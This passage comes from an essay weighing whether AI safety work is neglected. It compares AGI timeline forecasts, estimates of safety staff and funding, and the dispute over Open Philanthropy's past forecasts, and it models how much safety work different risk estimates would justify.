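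The forecast from Lifland and colleagues depends heavily on one report about one company. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's AI was improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of their group who expected advanced AI soonest, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

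Their forecasts also change a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a funder can't rebuild a five-year programme every quarter.

Even people who share much of the worry about advanced AI disagree about when it will arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they use tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and says the gap between the forecasts and this data is widening.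 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found none especially reliable.

Multiplying the institute's 25% by its 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a general AI system by October 2036 at 75%. Under the rule, if both groups thought AI equally dangerous, the Metaculus forecasters should want nearly four times as much safety work.

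Disagreement about the danger matters far more than disagreement about timing. In the institute's 2023 experiment, the worried group's estimate of the risk was about 170 times the sceptics'. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. A sceptic can therefore accept the shortest timeline in the table and still think enough people work on safety.

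### Counting the people, money and papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people work full time on AI safety, 600 on technical research and 500 on other work such as policy and advocacy. An earlier edition gave 400 for 2022, which suggests the field nearly tripled in three years, but some of that growth probably comes from more thorough counting, as it did in the surveys of AGI projects. The newer analysis found that the non-technical part grew only about 30% a year, and Longterm Wiki reports 21% a year for the technical part. At those rates the field would roughly double in three years.

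The count may include too many people at some organisations. It lists 25 at CFI, a research centre, but a CFI employee commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of transformative AI. Still, the count probably misses many more people than it overcounts. *Safety Research & Resources* notes that the count covers organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks once company laboratories and universities are included.

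Safety funding is harder to count. Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024, while another of its pages gives $150–400 million a year for safety research as a whole. A language model wrote some of the wiki's summaries, so these figures are only a rough guide. Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, says that investment in AI infrastructure is on track for $650–700 billion in 2026, which is about 1,600 to 4,700 times the wiki's estimate for safety research as a whole.

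The large ratio of infrastructure spending to safety spending doesn't by itself show that safety is neglected. Most infrastructure money buys chips, buildings and electricity, which are expensive however carefully people use them. A hospital also spends far more on its buildings than on fire alarms, and nobody can tell from the two budgets whether it has enough alarms. The ratio does show that safety's small share isn't due to a shortage of money in the industry.

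Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. That figure is old and excludes research that companies don't publish. It also depends on what counts as safety research, since a paper on why image classifiers fail in fog could be classed as safety research or as ordinary engineering.

In all these counts, work inside AI companies is the hardest to classify. Matthews credits the philosopher Amanda Askell with Claude's personality. Her work probably both stops Claude from deceiving people, which is safety work, and makes Claude pleasant to talk to, which sells subscriptions. An accountant could count all of her salary as safety spending or none of it, and a company that wants to look responsible will prefer to count all of it.

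If OpenAI monitored work costing $1 billion, its 20% monitoring overhead would come to about $200 million, more than the wiki's figure for all philanthropic funding in 2024. If companies are spending that much, it is wrong to say that almost nobody pays for safety. However, monitoring today's agents may do little to help control much more capable ones.

### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

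If forecasts should determine how much safety work people fund, a funder with bad forecasts could do a lot of damage. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving the month before) and its allies at Oxford of having expected AI too late and underestimated the danger. He wrote that these beliefs controlled funding before ChatGPT appeared, and asked people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

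His main evidence was two reports. In one, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, and when somebody could afford that much. She based the estimate partly on comparisons with brains and evolution, and her median date was 2050. In the other, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of several steps and put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky thinks this method makes risks look smaller than they are. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly these views. As a MIRI researcher, he had a stake in those decisions.

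Yudkowsky didn't think that allowing a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 protected Open Philanthropy from criticism. He compared the organization to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within the week, while someone else is trying to get people into the lifeboats.

One commenter, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that in about 2020 the organisation's overall view was that advanced AI was roughly thirty years away, with a 10% chance of ruin. But this commenter thought that view made little difference to technical grants, because people prefer to work on scenarios in which AI comes soon and is dangerous, which are easier to influence. Another commenter noted that Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's AI work, wrote in 2016 that he would have given AI a lower priority if he had not thought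 there was a more than 10% chance of advanced AI within twenty years.

Another reply appears to be by Karnofsky. Its writer argued that a good decision doesn't require a good forecast. In November 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. By the time of the dispute he thought it more likely than not by about 2031, and he conceded that his earlier dates might count as bad forecasts. But a 10% chance had been enough to make him act urgently, and he had spent a lot of time asking what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. He thought the people with the shortest timelines had wanted less policy work and more spending, and that following them would often have done harm.

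These replies are convincing about Open Philanthropy's choice of projects, because a funder can pick work that pays off if AI comes soon without thinking that likely. They are less convincing about how much it should have spent. If Karnofsky had thought in 2021 that AI was 50% likely by 2036, instead of 10%, the rule would have called for five times as much work. His defence has to be that little else was worth funding. That may be true, since the commenter from the research centre also remembered that in 2020 few projects to promote warnings about short timelines or high risk were ready for funding.

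Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. The same commenter remembered someone from Open Philanthropy refusing to say what they believed so that the people it funded would not copy them. Yudkowsky cited a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views and, he said, gave all the prize money to entries arguing for later AI or lower risk. A defender replied that Open Philanthropy had run the contest only because another funder had started it and then collapsed, and that it had not seemed excited by the entries.

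Two recollections suggest that Open Philanthropy's public image lagged behind its private thinking. Someone who worked on a later report, which implied earlier dates than Cotra's, said its basic model existed by December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. The report came out two months after ChatGPT, after a year of checks and revisions. Another commenter described a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people close to the organisation, who took short timelines seriously but asked everyone to keep this quiet. They feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. If the second account is accurate, it weakens the charge that everyone there thought advanced AI was far off, but supports the complaint that this was mostly what the public heard.

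It is too early to say whose dates were better. One commenter took Yudkowsky's half-serious bet and a later joke to imply a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI killing everyone. The commenter estimated that Cotra would have put AI capable of this at about 2056, and that Yudkowsky's forecast would therefore prove better only if such AI arrived before 2037. Yudkowsky replied that his actual answer had been that nobody knew. In 2026, the institute's experts gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, the same year Cotra had given six years earlier, though for a different kind of AI.

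### Matthews on the people who committed early

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He knew them mainly for donating to anti-malaria charities and was dismayed to find them talking about AI. He warned in an article that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting them from the world's poorest people. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

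Matthews had reasoned that if AI were a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He has since concluded that these groups were worse at prediction than he thought, or less interested in it. He had made the common mistake of treating other people's calm as evidence that there is nothing to worry about, when they may not have checked either.

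Three people he met in 2015 went on to unusual careers. Chris Olah helped found a field that studies the inner workings of neural networks and co-founded Anthropic. Askell works on Claude. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. By the rule, joining early could matter a lot. With logarithmic returns and the same *p*, one more person adds eleven times as much to a field of 100 as to a field of 1,100.

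But Matthews is remembering people who succeeded, and he mentions the Extropians as futurists whose predictions went badly wrong. He also works for the organisation that used to be Open Philanthropy, so he has reason to think well of this group. Most of all, events have confirmed the group's belief that AI would be important, but haven't shown whether it will be as dangerous as some of them feared. Nor have events shown whether the group's work has made AI safer, and two of the three went to a company that builds it.

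### When the claim of neglect holds

One test of whether the safety field has kept up is to compare its growth with the change in Karnofsky's forecast. His probability of advanced AI by 2036 rose about fivefold between 2021 and 2025, while the number of safety workers grew between twofold and nearly threefold from 2022 to 2025. Whether that was enough depends on how quickly extra work loses its value. Suppose the value of one more worker is proportional to 1/*x*ᵃ, where *x* is the number of workers. The best number of workers is then proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*a*, where *p* is the probability of advanced AI by 2036. Logarithmic returns are the case where *a* is 1.

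| Value of one more worker after the field doubles | *a* | Justified growth if *p* rises fivefold | Justified growth if *p* rises eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% of what it was | ½ | 25 times | 64 times |
| 50% | 1 | 5 times | 8 times |
| 25% | 2 | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |

For someone whose estimates changed as Karnofsky's did, the field has not grown enough to keep up, unless the value of extra work falls quickly. If the best projects already have staff and money, doubling the field may have been about right. Someone whose probability only doubled has no reason to think the field has become more neglected, even with logarithmic returns.

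This test assumes that the field was the right size to begin with. A rough estimate of what more work would achieve avoids that assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that safety funding is $400 million a year, the top of the wiki's range, and that doubling it for ten years, at an extra cost of $4 billion, would remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, as the worried group estimated, the extra funding would save 1.6 million of the eight billion people alive on average, at $2,500 each. If it is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimated, the funding would save 9,600 people, at a little over $400,000 each.

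American regulators routinely accept costs of around $10 million to prevent one death, so by their standard even the sceptics should support the extra work. But the best malaria charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. On these numbers, a donor who agrees with the sceptics should buy bed nets, as Matthews wanted in 2015, while one who agrees with the worried group should fund safety. The thousandth is a guess, and the result depends on it. If more research would not reduce the risk at all, it would not be worth funding, however high the risk.

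Very short timelines change which work people are neglecting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives within two years and a 25% chance that it arrives in the eight years after that. A student who needs two years of training can help only in the later case, so her *p* is 25%, not 75%. An engineer already at an AI company could move to safety next week and help in either case. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the most neglected options are moving companies' existing staff and computing power to safety, and slowing down. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would also give the student time to finish her training.

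The claim that AI safety is neglected is weakest for people who think the danger is tiny, or that today's research will be useless by the time anyone builds dangerous AI. It would also fail if AI companies were doing several times as much relevant safety work as outsiders can count. The companies could settle that last point by publishing how many people and how much computing power they devote to controlling future systems, separately from what they devote to making current products reliable.
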